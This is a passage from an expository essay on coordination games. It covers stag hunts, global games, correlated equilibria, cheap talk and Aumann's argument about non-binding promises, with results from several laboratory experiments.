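With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.8, two hunters can do this easily, because 0.99 is above 0.8. Even fifteen hunters can, because the probability that none of the other fourteen sees a hare is about 0.87. In this model, a hunter who sees no hare learns nothing about what the others have seen, so his doubts stay small. In the global game, a hunter who sees many hares has to assume his partner has seen about as many. Van Damme and Carlsson think the choice between the two models depends on the situation, and this seems right. Two banks lending to the same doubtful company share a source of uncertainty, while two people who may each catch a cold before a meeting don't.

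The argument also seems to require the players to work through a long induction, which people may not do. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, reply that the result is easy to use. In a large group, a player only has to suppose that every proportion of the others taking the risky action is equally likely, and choose the better action. They present this as a shortcut that lets an economist identify the outcome, and admit that it doesn't fully capture the players' reasoning. The shortcut gives the right answer, but a player who hasn't worked through the induction has no special reason to start from that assumption.

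*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* proves that games with many players and many actions still have only one outcome as the errors vanish, as long as a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. However, the outcome may now depend on the exact distribution of the errors, so an analyst who doesn't know this distribution may be unable to predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

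### What do people do in two-player games?

Charness had students in Barcelona play three stag hunts without any messages, over ten rounds with changing partners. In all three games, each player got 90 if both hunted the stag and 70 if both hunted hares, and a player who hunted hares while the other went for the stag got 80. The games differed only in what the lone stag hunter got:

| Payoff of a lone stag hunter | Product of losses, stag | Product of losses, hares | Share of choices for the stag |
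|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 400 | 40% |
| 10 | 100 | 3600 | 35% |
| 0 | 100 | 4900 | 29% |

Players mostly chose the risk-dominant action, and did so more often in later rounds. Both players hunted hares in 30 per cent of pairs in the first two rounds and in 55 per cent in the last two. Players chose the stag less often when it was riskier, but the evidence for this trend is weak. Charness divided the students into groups of six who played only among themselves, and when he counted each group as a single observation, the differences between the games weren't statistically significant. The groups differed a great deal. Some hunted stag often from the start and kept doing so, while in others everyone was soon hunting hares.

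Players can also fail to coordinate when both criteria select the same equilibrium. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports an experiment on a two-by-two game where one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Only half of the subjects chose the action for that equilibrium.

### What happens in larger groups?

Suppose there are n hunters, and all of them are needed to catch the stag. As before, success is worth 1 to each hunter, failure 0 and hunting hares x. With two hunters, van Damme and Carlsson show that all the theories they compare select hares when x is above 1/2. With more than two, the theories give different results, because a hunter must now have beliefs about how the others' choices are related.

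Werner Güth's rule, which keeps the product of losses as its criterion, amounts to assuming that all the others will do the same thing, with even odds on which. Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance starts from the belief that each of the others independently hunts hares with probability x. Güth and Kalkofen's rule has each of the others toss a fair coin. In the global game, the number of others who go for the stag is equally likely to be anything from none to all of them. These beliefs give the following thresholds, above which each theory selects hares:

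| Belief about the others | 2 hunters | 3 hunters | 15 hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All act alike, with even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each hunts hares with probability x | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Each tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00006 |
| Every number is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Güth's threshold doesn't depend on the number of hunters. Van Damme and Carlsson find this somewhat counterintuitive, and Güth saw it as a possible weakness. Under the other three theories, the stag becomes harder to choose as the group grows, but how much harder varies greatly between them.

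Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a game of this type with students at Texas A&M University. Crawford describes the design and the results in detail. In each round, every member of a group chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without communicating, and the experimenters then announced the lowest level that anyone had chosen. A subject's payoff for the round, in dollars, was

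0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each subject earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a subject who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Economists call this the weakest-link game because the lowest effort in the group limits what everyone earns. If all the others choose the same level, a subject's best response is to match them, so everyone choosing the same level is an equilibrium at any of the seven levels. Everyone prefers the equilibrium at 7.

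Groups of 14 to 16 subjects began with widely scattered choices and then moved rapidly towards the bottom. The experimenters next made effort free, restored the original payoffs, and finally split some of the groups into pairs (and in one case a group of three):

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| 14–16 subjects | 72% reached the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| Same groups, effort costs nothing | 84% began at the highest effort, and 96% reached it by the fifth round |
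| Same groups, original payoffs again | 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Pairs that stayed together | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |
| Pairs that changed every round | No clear trend |

The subjects had evidently understood the game, because almost all of them chose the highest effort, 7, as soon as it became safe. When it became risky again, they went back to the lowest effort, even though they had just seen nearly everyone choose 7.

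The payoff from one extra unit of effort helps explain the difference between pairs and large groups. The unit costs 10 cents and returns 20 cents if everyone else also provides it, so it is worthwhile if the probability that everyone else does so is above 1/2. In a pair, a subject only has to think that the partner is more likely than not to match the extra unit. In a group of 15, all fourteen others have to match it. If they choose independently, the subject must be about 95 per cent sure of each of them, since 0.95 to the power of 14 is just under 1/2. If the subject is 80 per cent sure of each, the chance that all fourteen match it is only 4 per cent.

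A choice between two neighbouring effort levels corresponds to x = 1/2 in the table of thresholds. In pairs, all four theories then favour neither high nor low effort, which fits the lack of a trend when partners changed. With 15 players, three of the theories predict low effort, which is what the large groups chose, while Güth's rule still favours neither. The experiment therefore supports the view that group size matters, but it can't distinguish between the three theories that agree on this.

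In the pairs that stayed together, a subject could try to influence the partner's later choices. Choosing 7 against a partner who chooses 1 costs 60 cents in that round, but it gains 60 cents in every later round if the partner switches to 7. In a large group, one person can't raise the minimum unless everyone else who chose it also chooses a higher number. Crawford thinks that subjects in all the other conditions used past rounds mainly to predict each other, and that only the fixed pairs also tried to influence each other. We therefore can't take the fixed pairs' success as evidence of what two strangers would do in a single round.

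Large groups don't always end up choosing the lowest effort. In further experiments, van Huyck and his colleagues based payoffs on the group's median effort instead of its minimum, and subjects earned less for being far from the median. Everyone still did best if all chose 7. Groups of nine almost always settled on a single effort level within five or ten rounds, but that level was whatever the median had been in the first round. One cautious person can lower the minimum but hardly affects the median, so the first median announced gave these groups a focal point they could all safely follow.

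### Following a recommendation

Players who can't find a focal point in their situation can create one. At Crawford's crossroads, drivers can't tell their roles apart, so half end up going and half stopping, and two drivers who meet coordinate only half the time. A traffic light solves this by showing green to one driver and red to the other. Each driver wants to stop on red if the driver on the other road goes on green, so the light would work without police or fines.

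Aumann introduced a general version of this idea, the correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A device draws a combination of actions according to known probabilities and recommends to each player their own part of it. Let π(a, b) be the probability that it recommends a to one player and b to the other. The rule is a correlated equilibrium if, for every action a that the first player may be advised to take and every alternative a′,

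Σ π(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all the actions b of the other player, and if the same is true for the second player. This means that a player who knows only their own recommendation can't gain by disobeying it, as long as the other obeys. In effect, Aumann's condition applies the test for a self-enforcing agreement to recommendations that the players receive separately. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which one player's recommendation contains no information about the other's.

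Chicken shows what separate recommendations can add. Each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. Without a device to make recommendations, the only equilibrium that treats the drivers alike is the mixed one. If the other driver swerves with probability s, a driver expects 6s + 2(1 − s) from swerving and 7s from going straight. These are equal when s = 2/3, so in this equilibrium each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and expects 14/3, or about 4.67. They crash one time in nine.

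A traffic light that directs one driver to go straight and the other to swerve prevents a crash. But if it lets each driver go straight half the time, each gets an average payoff of 4.5, which is lower than in the mixed equilibrium because the drivers never both swerve.

The device could also pick one of the three crash-free outcomes at random, each with probability 1/3, and tell each driver only what that driver should do.

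| Recommendation | What the driver can infer | Payoff from obeying | Payoff from disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Straight** | The other's advice is to swerve | 7 | 6 |
| **Swerve** | The other's advice is equally likely to be swerve or straight | (6 + 2)/2 = 4 | (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 |

Both drivers follow the device's advice, they never crash, and each averages (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. A third of the time they both swerve, which they couldn't have agreed to do openly, because a driver who knew the other would swerve would go straight and get 7. The device prevents this by hiding each driver's advice from the other.

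The device can't tell both drivers to swerve every time. A driver told to swerve obeys only if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other is going straight. The best the device can do for both drivers equally is to tell both to swerve half the time and send each of them straight alone a quarter of the time. Each driver then averages 5.25, and a driver told to swerve is indifferent between obeying and going straight. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences makes the same point with its example of two countries, where a mediator's recommendations can rule out war and sometimes produce a negotiated settlement, but the mediator can't recommend a settlement every time.

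### What does the device need?

Nobody has to enforce the recommendations, but the drivers must know the probabilities and believe that the device follows them and doesn't show either driver the other's advice. They must also expect each other to obey. A driver advised to go straight does better by obeying than by swerving only if the other will swerve with a probability above 2/3.

Obeying the device is also not the only equilibrium. If one driver is known to go straight whatever the device recommends, the other should always swerve. So the device doesn't remove all strategic uncertainty, though a recommendation that both players know they will receive is an obvious one to follow. The signals' meanings are also arbitrary. In Crawford's model of the crossroads, the drivers learn to use the light, but they could just as well have learned to stop on green.

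The players may not need a machine or a mediator if they can observe something related, such as the weather or a news event. The Academy also reports a later result by Aumann that requires no deliberate signals. If the players start from the same probabilities and their rationality is common knowledge, their actions form a correlated equilibrium in which each player's private information takes the place of a recommendation.

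Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute than Nash equilibria. The conditions for obedience are linear in the probabilities, so linear programming can quickly find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, even for large tables. A mediator can therefore find good recommendations in games where the players couldn't find a good Nash equilibrium themselves.

### Can the players replace the device by talking?

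If the players need only a public coin flip, they can produce one by talking. Suppose Rowena and Colin each say "heads" or "tails" at the same moment, and go to the concert if they match and to the play if they don't. As long as one of them picks at random, each event has probability 1/2 whatever the other says. Once they know the result, neither wants to go to the other event alone. Each gets an average payoff of 1.5, compared with 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium. They have to speak simultaneously, because if Colin hears Rowena's word first, he can pick his own so that they go to the play.

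Open conversation between two players can't replace private recommendations. After the drivers in Chicken talk, both have heard everything that was said. They must then play a Nash equilibrium of the original game, or one of them would deviate, so talking can only help them choose among the three Nash equilibria. The two drivers' payoffs total 9 in each pure equilibrium and 28/3 in the mixed one. However they mix these equilibria, the average of their two payoffs can't exceed 14/3, which is less than the 5 each driver gets from the device.

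To do better, they need to hide part of the draw from each other. They could write the three outcomes on three cards, with one driver's part on each half, and seal the cards in envelopes. After both have shuffled the envelopes, they draw one, cut it down the middle, and each look at their own half. If the drivers only have a computer connection, they can use cryptography instead of envelopes, provided neither can break the code.

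In the stag hunt, a mediator can recommend the stag to both hunters. Each will follow the recommendation if he is more than 7/8 sure that the other will, so it succeeds if it gives them that much confidence in each other. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, no amount of confidence would make a player follow advice to cooperate, because defecting is dominant, meaning that he does better by defecting whatever the other player does.

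## When should a non-binding promise be believed?

Suppose one of the hunters can tell the other what he plans to do before they both choose. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk because sending it has no direct effect on payoffs, it binds no one, and the listener cannot check it.

Talk can only change the outcome if the listener responds to it, and nothing in the payoff table makes him respond. Suppose we start from the equilibrium in which both hunters go for hares and add a round of talk in which the speaker picks his words at random and the listener ignores them. The speaker can't gain by choosing his words more carefully because the listener ignores them, and the listener can't gain by paying attention because the words are random, so both still hunt hares. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call this a babbling equilibrium and point out that one always exists. We can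 build one on any equilibrium of any game, so a round of talk never removes an equilibrium. Heller and Kuzmics (2022) write in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* that communication alone "only adds equilibria", such as the one in which Rowena and Colin toss a coin by talking.

Even when the listener responds, equilibrium doesn't determine what the words mean. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a company wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an easier one if it is low, and Sally wants the same. It is an equilibrium for her to tell the truth. But she could equally well say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low ability, or always say the opposite of the truth, as long as the company interprets her accordingly.

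Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd in a case like Sally's. They argue that people who share a language start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. A listener may disbelieve a promise, but he won't treat it as meaningless.

### Two tests for a promise

Farrell and Rabin suggest that the listener ask whether a statement of intent is self-committing and whether it is self-signalling. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true.

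Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, give both ideas a formal definition. Let u(a, b) be the speaker's payoff when he plays a and the listener plays b, and let B(a) be the listener's best response to a. Action a is self-committing if

u(a, B(a)) > u(a′, B(a)) for every other action a′,

which is true exactly when a and B(a) form a strict Nash equilibrium. They define self-signalling as a property of the whole game. It holds if

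u(a, B(a)) > u(a, b) for every a and every b other than B(a),

so that whatever the speaker is going to do, he wants the listener to make the best response to it.

The reference games give these results:

| Promise | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** "I will cooperate" | No. A listener who believes it defects, and the speaker then gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating | No. A speaker who plans to defect also wants the listener to cooperate (5 against 1) |
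| **Battle of the sexes:** "I will go to the concert" | Yes. If Colin believes it, he goes there, and Rowena gets 2 by going and 0 by staying away | Yes. If Rowena were going to the play, she would want Colin there (1 against 0) |
| **Chicken:** "I will go straight" | Yes. A listener who believes it swerves, and the speaker gets 7 by going straight and 6 by swerving | No. A speaker who plans to swerve also wants the listener to swerve (6 against 2) |
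| **Stag hunt:** "I will hunt the stag" | Yes. A listener who believes it hunts the stag, and the speaker gets 9 by joining him and 8 by hunting hares | No. A speaker who plans to hunt hares also wants the listener to hunt the stag (8 against 7) |

In the battle of the sexes, a message from one player is enough to coordinate them. If only Rowena can speak, they go to the concert, and if only Colin can speak, they go to the play. But if both speak at once, Rowena may say "concert" while Colin says "play". Each message passes both tests, but the players still don't know which event to choose. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people on a pavement who keep stepping aside in the same direction.

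Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, showed that talk in such games can achieve partial coordination, but never complete coordination if there is even a small conflict of interest. As Ellingsen and Östling (2010) describe his model in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, players who name the same equilibrium play it, and players who fail to agree fall back on the mixed equilibrium. Rowena and Colin each expect 2/3 without talk. By our calculation, if they have one round of simultaneous messages, each names their own favourite with probability 0.8 and the other's favourite otherwise. They agree 32 per cent of the time, and each expects about 0.93. A second round raises this to 0.996. Further rounds bring it closer to 1, the payoff from letting the other choose, which is still below the 1.5 each would expect from a coin toss.

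### Aumann's argument about the stag hunt

The promise to hunt the stag passes the first test and fails the second. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, Aumann argued that it is therefore worthless. His argument has five steps:

1. A hunter who plans to hunt the stag wants the other to hunt it too, because he gets 9 with a partner and 0 alone.
2. A hunter who plans to hunt hares also wants the other to hunt the stag, because he gets 8 without a competitor and 7 with one.
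3. Saying "I will hunt the stag" costs nothing, and if it has any effect, it makes the other more likely to hunt the stag.
4. Both kinds of hunter therefore say it.
5. A listener who knows this learns nothing from hearing it, so he does what he would have done without it.

An agreement to hunt the stag, in the words of Aumann's that Charness quotes, "conveys no information about what the players will do".

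The first two steps follow from the payoff table, though the second depends on what a lone hare hunter gets. If hares were easier to catch with two people driving them, so that a lone hare hunter got 6 instead of 8, a hunter who planned to hunt hares would want the other to do the same (7 against 6) and would have no reason to send the other after the stag. The promise would then be self-signalling, and Aumann's objection would not arise.

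The fourth step assumes that hunters have no qualms about lying. If some do, the promise carries information, but perhaps not enough to change what the listener does. Suppose the listener initially thinks the speaker is equally likely to hunt the stag or hares. Everyone who plans to hunt the stag promises to do so, and so does a fraction h of those who plan to hunt hares. After hearing the promise, the listener believes the speaker will hunt the stag with probability 1/(1 + h). He will hunt the stag himself only if this probability is above 7/8, so h must be below 1/7. If half of the hare hunters are too honest to lie, the probability rises only to 2/3, and he still hunts hares.

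Giving the words an agreed meaning doesn't make the promise believable either. Ellingsen and Östling report a 2007 result by Pei-yu Lo, who assumed that players commonly know what the words mean and expect each other to behave rationally given that knowledge. The message "I will hunt hares" is then weakly dominated, meaning it never does better for the speaker than "I will hunt the stag" and sometimes does worse. Speakers therefore always promise to hunt the stag, but hunting the stag and hunting hares both remain possible afterwards.

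### Does the speaker decide before speaking?

Aumann distinguishes speakers by what they plan to do, so his argument applies most clearly to speakers who already have a plan. In a 1988 passage that Charness quotes, Farrell accepted the argument for a speaker who chooses his action before his message, but thought matters were "rather unclear" when the message comes first.

Suppose a hunter has promised to hunt the stag but hasn't yet decided whether to do it. He thinks the listener believes him with probability q and will otherwise hunt hares, so he keeps his promise if q is above the usual threshold of 7/8. The listener should therefore believe the promise if she thinks the speaker is confident of being believed. If he is less confident, he has a reason to make the promise and break it. When q is 1/2, he gets 7.5 on average by promising to hunt the stag and then hunting hares, compared with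 7 if he keeps quiet and both hunt hares. Trust and distrust can each be self-fulfilling, and Charness describes Aumann's view and the opposite one as both internally consistent.

Whether to believe a promise depends on when the speaker makes up his mind, which may be well before he officially acts. A hunter who telephones the night before may already have packed his snares. Farrell's distinction explains why promises might work, but the listener usually can't tell which kind of speaker he is dealing with.

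Farrell and Rabin see the force of Aumann's argument but "suspect that cheap talk will do a good deal" to bring about the stag hunt. They don't derive this from a model. They do offer a comparison with business, where an invitation to collude also fails the self-signalling test, because a firm wants its rival to restrict output whether or not it intends to do the same. Antitrust law nevertheless disapproves of competitors who talk about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think that common sense and experiments generally support the law. (Charness's laboratory results also favour their suspicion, as long as the speaker sends the message before acting.)

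### When some speakers have no reason to keep the promise

Plans are hard to analyse because a player can change them at any time. Baliga and Morris instead give the speaker a hidden cost, which lets them use ordinary equilibrium analysis without first deciding which messages a listener should find credible.

Two firms each decide whether to invest. A firm that invests pays a cost, and it earns 100 from its investment only if the other firm invests too. Each firm also receives a spillover x whenever the other invests, whether or not it invests itself. The spillover may be positive, for example if investment increases local demand, or negative, for example if one firm's new software causes trouble for the other. Firm 2's cost is known to be 90. Firm 1's cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only firm 1 knows which. If its cost is 110, firm 1 does better by not investing,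 whatever firm 2 does.

Without talk, neither firm invests. Firm 2 gains 10 by investing if firm 1 also invests and loses 90 if firm 1 doesn't. Even if a low-cost firm 1 is certain to invest, firm 2's expected gain from investing is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10. The spillover doesn't affect this calculation because firm 2 receives it whether or not it invests.

Now firm 1 can say whether its costs are low, and the sign of the spillover decides everything:

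| Spillover | Payoff to each firm if both have low costs and invest | Payoff to a high-cost firm 1 if only firm 2 invests | Result with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x = −1** | 9 | −1 | Firm 1 can tell the truth, and both invest whenever its costs are low |
| **x = 1** | 11 | 1 | Nobody invests in any equilibrium |

With a negative spillover, a high-cost firm 1 doesn't want firm 2 to invest, so it has no reason to lie about its costs. If the spillover is positive, it would claim to have low costs, and a firm that really has low costs could no longer distinguish itself. Raising the reward for successful cooperation from 9 to 11 therefore ends cooperation. The cause is the extra payoff to the high-cost firm, which never cooperates.

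Baliga and Morris prove a more general version for games in which only the speaker has private information. If the listener has just two actions and every type of speaker wants him to take the same one, talk can't convey anything. Truthful talk is possible if the game is self-signalling for every type and the equilibrium that follows each announcement is the one the speaker would choose if he could commit to an action. When the listener has more than two actions, talk may convey some information even if all types of speaker want the same thing, but Baliga and Morris consider this very fragile.

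Aumann's argument depends on a speaker like the high-cost firm, which won't keep its promise whatever the listener does. His own stag hunt has no such player, since each hunter would hunt the stag if he were sure the other would. Baliga and Morris acknowledge that evolutionary models and experiments seem to favour the self-committing test when everyone knows the payoffs. Their result gives a listener good reason to distrust a promise if he thinks a fair number of speakers could never gain by keeping their word. If only one firm in twenty had high costs, firm 2 would expect to gain 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 by investing, provided it expected a low-cost firm 1 to invest. The promise would then work if it led both firms to expect investment, as in the original stag hunt, even if it revealed nothing about firm 1's costs.

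### What if listeners believe whatever they can?

Several theories rule out babbling by giving messages a default meaning. In *Believing When Credible*, Schlag and Vida (2020) turn Farrell's remark about timing into a model. The speaker first chooses a language, a way of dividing up his possible actions. In the stag hunt he can use a language with two messages, "stag" and "hares", or one whose only message is "stag or hares", which amounts to saying nothing. A language is credible if, in some equilibrium, the speaker would be truthful with every message and the listener would believe every one. Schlag and Vida then assume that both players understand that the listener believes any message from a credible language.

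In Aumann's game, a language with the two messages "stag" and "hares" is credible if the speaker hasn't acted yet. If the listener believes him, a speaker who says "hares" wants to hunt hares, and one who says "stag" wants to hunt the stag. The speaker can therefore choose this language and say "stag", and both hunt the stag in every equilibrium of the kind Schlag and Vida consider. He doesn't have to say it, because both know that he could have and that the listener would have believed him. If the speaker has already acted, the language isn't credible, because a speaker who has chosen hares would also say "stag". All three Nash equilibria of the original game then remain possible.

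The result depends mainly on the assumption about belief, and timing alone would not be enough. Schlag and Vida discuss a 2013 model by Zultan in which talk about intentions makes the efficient outcome possible, but an inefficient equilibrium with informative messages also survives. In an earlier version of their paper, Schlag and Vida (2015) write that a willingness to believe makes most sense between players who know each other, and they offer it only as a benchmark for strangers.

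Speaking before acting isn't always better than speaking afterward. In some games, both players like the same outcome best, but there is also an action that the speaker uses with some probability in every equilibrium, so he can't credibly say that he won't use it. A language is credible only if the listener could believe all of its messages, so this one message makes the whole language not credible, and talk about intentions may achieve nothing. A speaker who has already acted doesn't have this problem, because he wants the listener to know what he did.

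In *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection*, Jamison (2020) models a conversation of unlimited length instead of a single message. The players start from a common forecast of how people usually play the game, which may come from a social convention. An announcement is credible only if the announced action is close to a best response, either to the forecast or to the average of what the other player has credibly announced so far. At the start, any self-committing announcement is credible. Players can erase their own past announcements at any point and start again.

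Jamison shows that if such a conversation settles down, it settles on a Nash equilibrium, and that any Nash equilibrium can be the end point. He also shows that players reach an efficient equilibrium if they avoid any way of conducting the conversation that another way weakly dominates. In Aumann's game, this means that both hunters hunt the stag. One hunter can open with "stag" even if the forecast is gloomy, the other can answer "stag" as the best response, and by the end each expects the other to hunt it. A hunter who had hoped to deceive the other now expects 9 from keeping his word and 8 from breaking it.

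Jamison's model rules out babbling because credible announcements automatically change beliefs and the conversation itself doesn't have to be in equilibrium. Requiring equilibrium would assume that the players already knew each other's way of talking, so it is reasonable to drop that requirement for people meeting for the first time. But the model also prevents a listener who suspects the speaker of secretly planning to hunt hares from acting on that suspicion, so it leaves out the doubt that Aumann's argument relies on.

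### What if the players can always talk again?

Heller and Kuzmics use a condition called communication-proofness, which Blume and Sobel introduced in 1995. An equilibrium is communication-proof if, after the players have talked, a further chance to talk would not let them move together to another equilibrium that is better for both. (Coalition-proofness applies a similar test to agreements within groups.)

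Heller and Kuzmics study players who want to match each other's choice of left or right but have private preferences between the two. A player of type u gets u if both choose right, 1 − u if both choose left, and 0 if they fail to match. Two pedestrians who meet face to face play this game if each plans to turn in a particular direction afterwards. An equilibrium of this game is communication-proof exactly when it has three properties: the players always match, they choose the side that both prefer if there is one, and they reveal which side they prefer but not how strongly.

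Aumann's game lies outside this model, since a lone hare hunter gets 8 instead of 0. If we apply the definition anyway, the equilibrium in which both hunt hares fails, because the hunters could talk again and switch to the stag, and the one in which both hunt the stag passes. But this assumes that the second conversation would succeed. A hunter who plans to hunt hares has the same reason to promise the stag in the second conversation as in the first, so someone who accepts Aumann's argument has no reason to accept the prediction that both will hunt the stag.

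An evolutionary argument, which Heller and Kuzmics trace to Robson (1990), offers more support. Suppose everyone in a population hunts hares, and a few newcomers use a new signal. They hunt the stag with anyone who gives the signal and hares with everyone else. They get 9 when they meet each other and 7 otherwise, so they do better than the rest and their numbers grow.

Impostors could learn the signal and still hunt hares. An impostor who meets a newcomer gets 8, which is more than the 7 he would get without the signal but less than the 9 that newcomers get with each other. A newcomer who meets an impostor gets 0. Newcomers do better on average than impostors as long as they make up more than 7/8 of those who use the signal. But in the prisoner's dilemma, an impostor would get 5 from meeting a cooperator, while a cooperator would get only 3, so the signal would soon be worthless. The secret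 handshake therefore protects the stag hunters fairly well, but only if few impostors turn up at the start.

### What if people reason only a few steps ahead?

The last approach drops the assumption that players are sure of each other's rationality. In a level-k model, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. Ellingsen and Östling add a slight preference for honesty, which matters only when a player is otherwise indifferent about what to say. Level-0 players don't understand how messages or actions affect payoffs, so they are always indifferent and tell the truth.

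Without talk, a level-1 hunter goes for hares, which are the better choice at even odds, and so does everyone at a higher level. If one hunter can send a message, they behave as follows:

| Level | As speaker | As listener |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Chooses at random and announces it truthfully | Chooses at random and ignores the message |
| **1** | Says "hares" and hunts hares | Does what the speaker announces |
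| **2 and above** | Says "stag" and hunts the stag | Does what the speaker announces |

A level-1 speaker thinks the listener will ignore him, so he plays it safe by hunting hares and truthfully says so. A level-2 speaker expects the listener to believe him and promises to hunt the stag. A level-2 listener expects to hear "hares". If he hears "stag" instead, he takes the speaker for an honest level-0 player and hunts the stag too. If there are no actual level-0 players, the share of pairs who hunt the stag equals the share of speakers at level 2 or above.

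In the model, it can also help if both hunters speak. When they do, level-1 players announce stag or hares at random and hunt whatever the other player announces, while level-2 players say "stag" and hunt it whatever they hear. Two level-1 players hunt different animals half the time, but a level-1 player who meets someone at a higher level now hunts the stag. With Aumann's payoffs and only levels 1 to 3, two-way talk gives a higher average payoff than one-way talk if fewer than two thirds of the players are at level 1.

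Without the preference for honesty, talk has no effect in this model. The explanation is also a little strange, because sophisticated listeners trust the promise only because they mistake the speaker for someone who doesn't understand the game. Ellingsen and Östling defend the general idea with a game in which one player has a dominant action, and the other would gain 1 by relying on it but lose 10 if that player made a mistake. Two fully rational players wouldn't need to talk, but Ellingsen and Östling think many people would still want some reassurance before taking the risk.

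Talk can lower the average payoff in Chicken. With the payoffs used earlier, a level-1 driver expects 4 from swerving and 3.5 from going straight, so two level-1 drivers who can't talk both swerve and get 6 each. If one of them can speak, he announces that he will swerve, and the other goes straight. No one crashes, but their average payoff falls to 4.5. In a population of levels 1 to 3, one-way talk lowers the average payoff if fewer than about 37 per cent of drivers are at level 2.

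In Aumann's game, Schlag and Vida expect every pair to hunt the stag if the speaker talks before acting. Ellingsen and Östling, using the level-k model, expect some cautious speakers to say they will hunt hares, the safe choice, and mean it. An experimenter can look for such speakers by recording both messages and actions.

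## Do people keep promises they are free to break?

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross recorded what players announced and what they then did in a stag hunt. The safe action pays 800 points whatever the other player does. The risky action pays each player 1000 if both choose it, and nothing to a player who chooses it alone. Charness gives their results for the last 11 of 22 rounds. Without messages, 0 per cent of pairs reached the efficient outcome, in which both take the risk. The figure was 53 per cent when one player could announce a choice, and 90 per cent when both made announcements at the same time.

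In this game, players who mean to play safe get 800 whatever their partner does, so they gain nothing by persuading their partner to take the risk. Aumann's argument that a promise to take the risk is worthless depends on such a gain, so it doesn't apply here.

### Promises from both players

Clark and colleagues tested Aumann's argument by running this game next to a slightly different one:

| | Cooper's game | Aumann's game |
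|---|---|---|
| Both take the risk | 1000 each | 1000 each |
| Both play safe | 800 each | 700 each |
| Only one takes the risk | 0, and 800 for the other | 0, and 900 for the other |

Aumann's argument applies to the second game, where a player who plays safe gets 200 more if the partner takes the risk. Half of the experiment's 160 subjects could communicate. In each round, they completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on their screens, saw their partner's announcement, and then chose. The instructions told them that they didn't have to do what they had announced.

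| | Cooper's game, no talk | Cooper's game, talk | Aumann's game, no talk | Aumann's game, talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both took the risk | 2% | 70% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Only one took the risk | 30% | 13.5% | 27% | 47% |
| Both played safe | 68% | 16.5% | 67.5% | 34.5% |
| Average payoff | 684 | 886 | 649 | 638 |

The last row follows from the other three. In Aumann's game, talking led more people to take the risk, but they often took it alone, so the average payoff fell slightly.

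Subjects promised to take the risk about equally often in both games, in 86 per cent of messages in Cooper's and 81 per cent in Aumann's. But after both players had announced the risky action, over 96 per cent of choices in Cooper's game were risky, compared with just under 50 per cent in Aumann's. In Aumann's game, 130 pairs agreed to take the risk and both players did in 32 of them, about what we would expect if each player had tossed a coin.

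The players who distrusted these promises were right. After agreeing to take the risk, players who took it averaged about 500 points, while those who played safe averaged about 800. Clark and colleagues calculate that the best strategy was to promise to take the risk and then play safe, as Aumann feared.

A smaller test used a third game, in which a lone safe player gets 700 and two safe players get 900 each. This makes a promise to take the risk self-signalling. Subjects mostly kept their agreements. Pairs who agreed to take the risk did so 18 times out of 25, and pairs who agreed to play safe did so 21 times out of 22. But only about half of the messages announced the risky action, and many subjects used talk to secure the 900 points. Credible promises helped subjects predict each other but didn't lead them to the better equilibrium, perhaps because it paid only 100 points more.

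In *Coordination in games with incomplete information*, McDaniel (2011) also compared stag hunts with and without self-signalling promises, but only one player in each pair knew whether the game was a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Talk helped the informed players only in the version with the lower risk. But the payoff change that made the promise self-signalling in the stag hunt also made the efficient equilibrium risk-dominant, so we can't tell which of the two effects made talk useful. The third Manchester game avoids this problem because playing safe remains risk-dominant there.

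### Promises from one player

Charness's students in Barcelona played the three stag hunts described earlier, but one member of each pair first marked "I intend to play" A or B on a paper form, which the experimenters passed to their partner. Aumann's argument applies to all three games. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 90 if both cooperate and 70 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 120 and the other player gets 10.

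A further treatment tested Farrell's reply that promises might work if speakers choose their actions after their messages. It used the opposite order. Speakers filled in their decision sheets before they received the message forms, and the listeners knew this.

| Treatment | Speakers who announced the stag or cooperation | Of these, speakers whose action matched | Pairs in which both did it |
|---|---|---|---|
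| Stag hunts, message first | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, action first | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Stag hunts, no messages | – | – | 16% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message first | 79% | 10% | 2% |

When the message came first, senders nearly always kept their promises and listeners nearly always relied on them. The risk to a lone stag hunter hardly mattered, since between 84 and 88 per cent of pairs hunted the stag in all three games.

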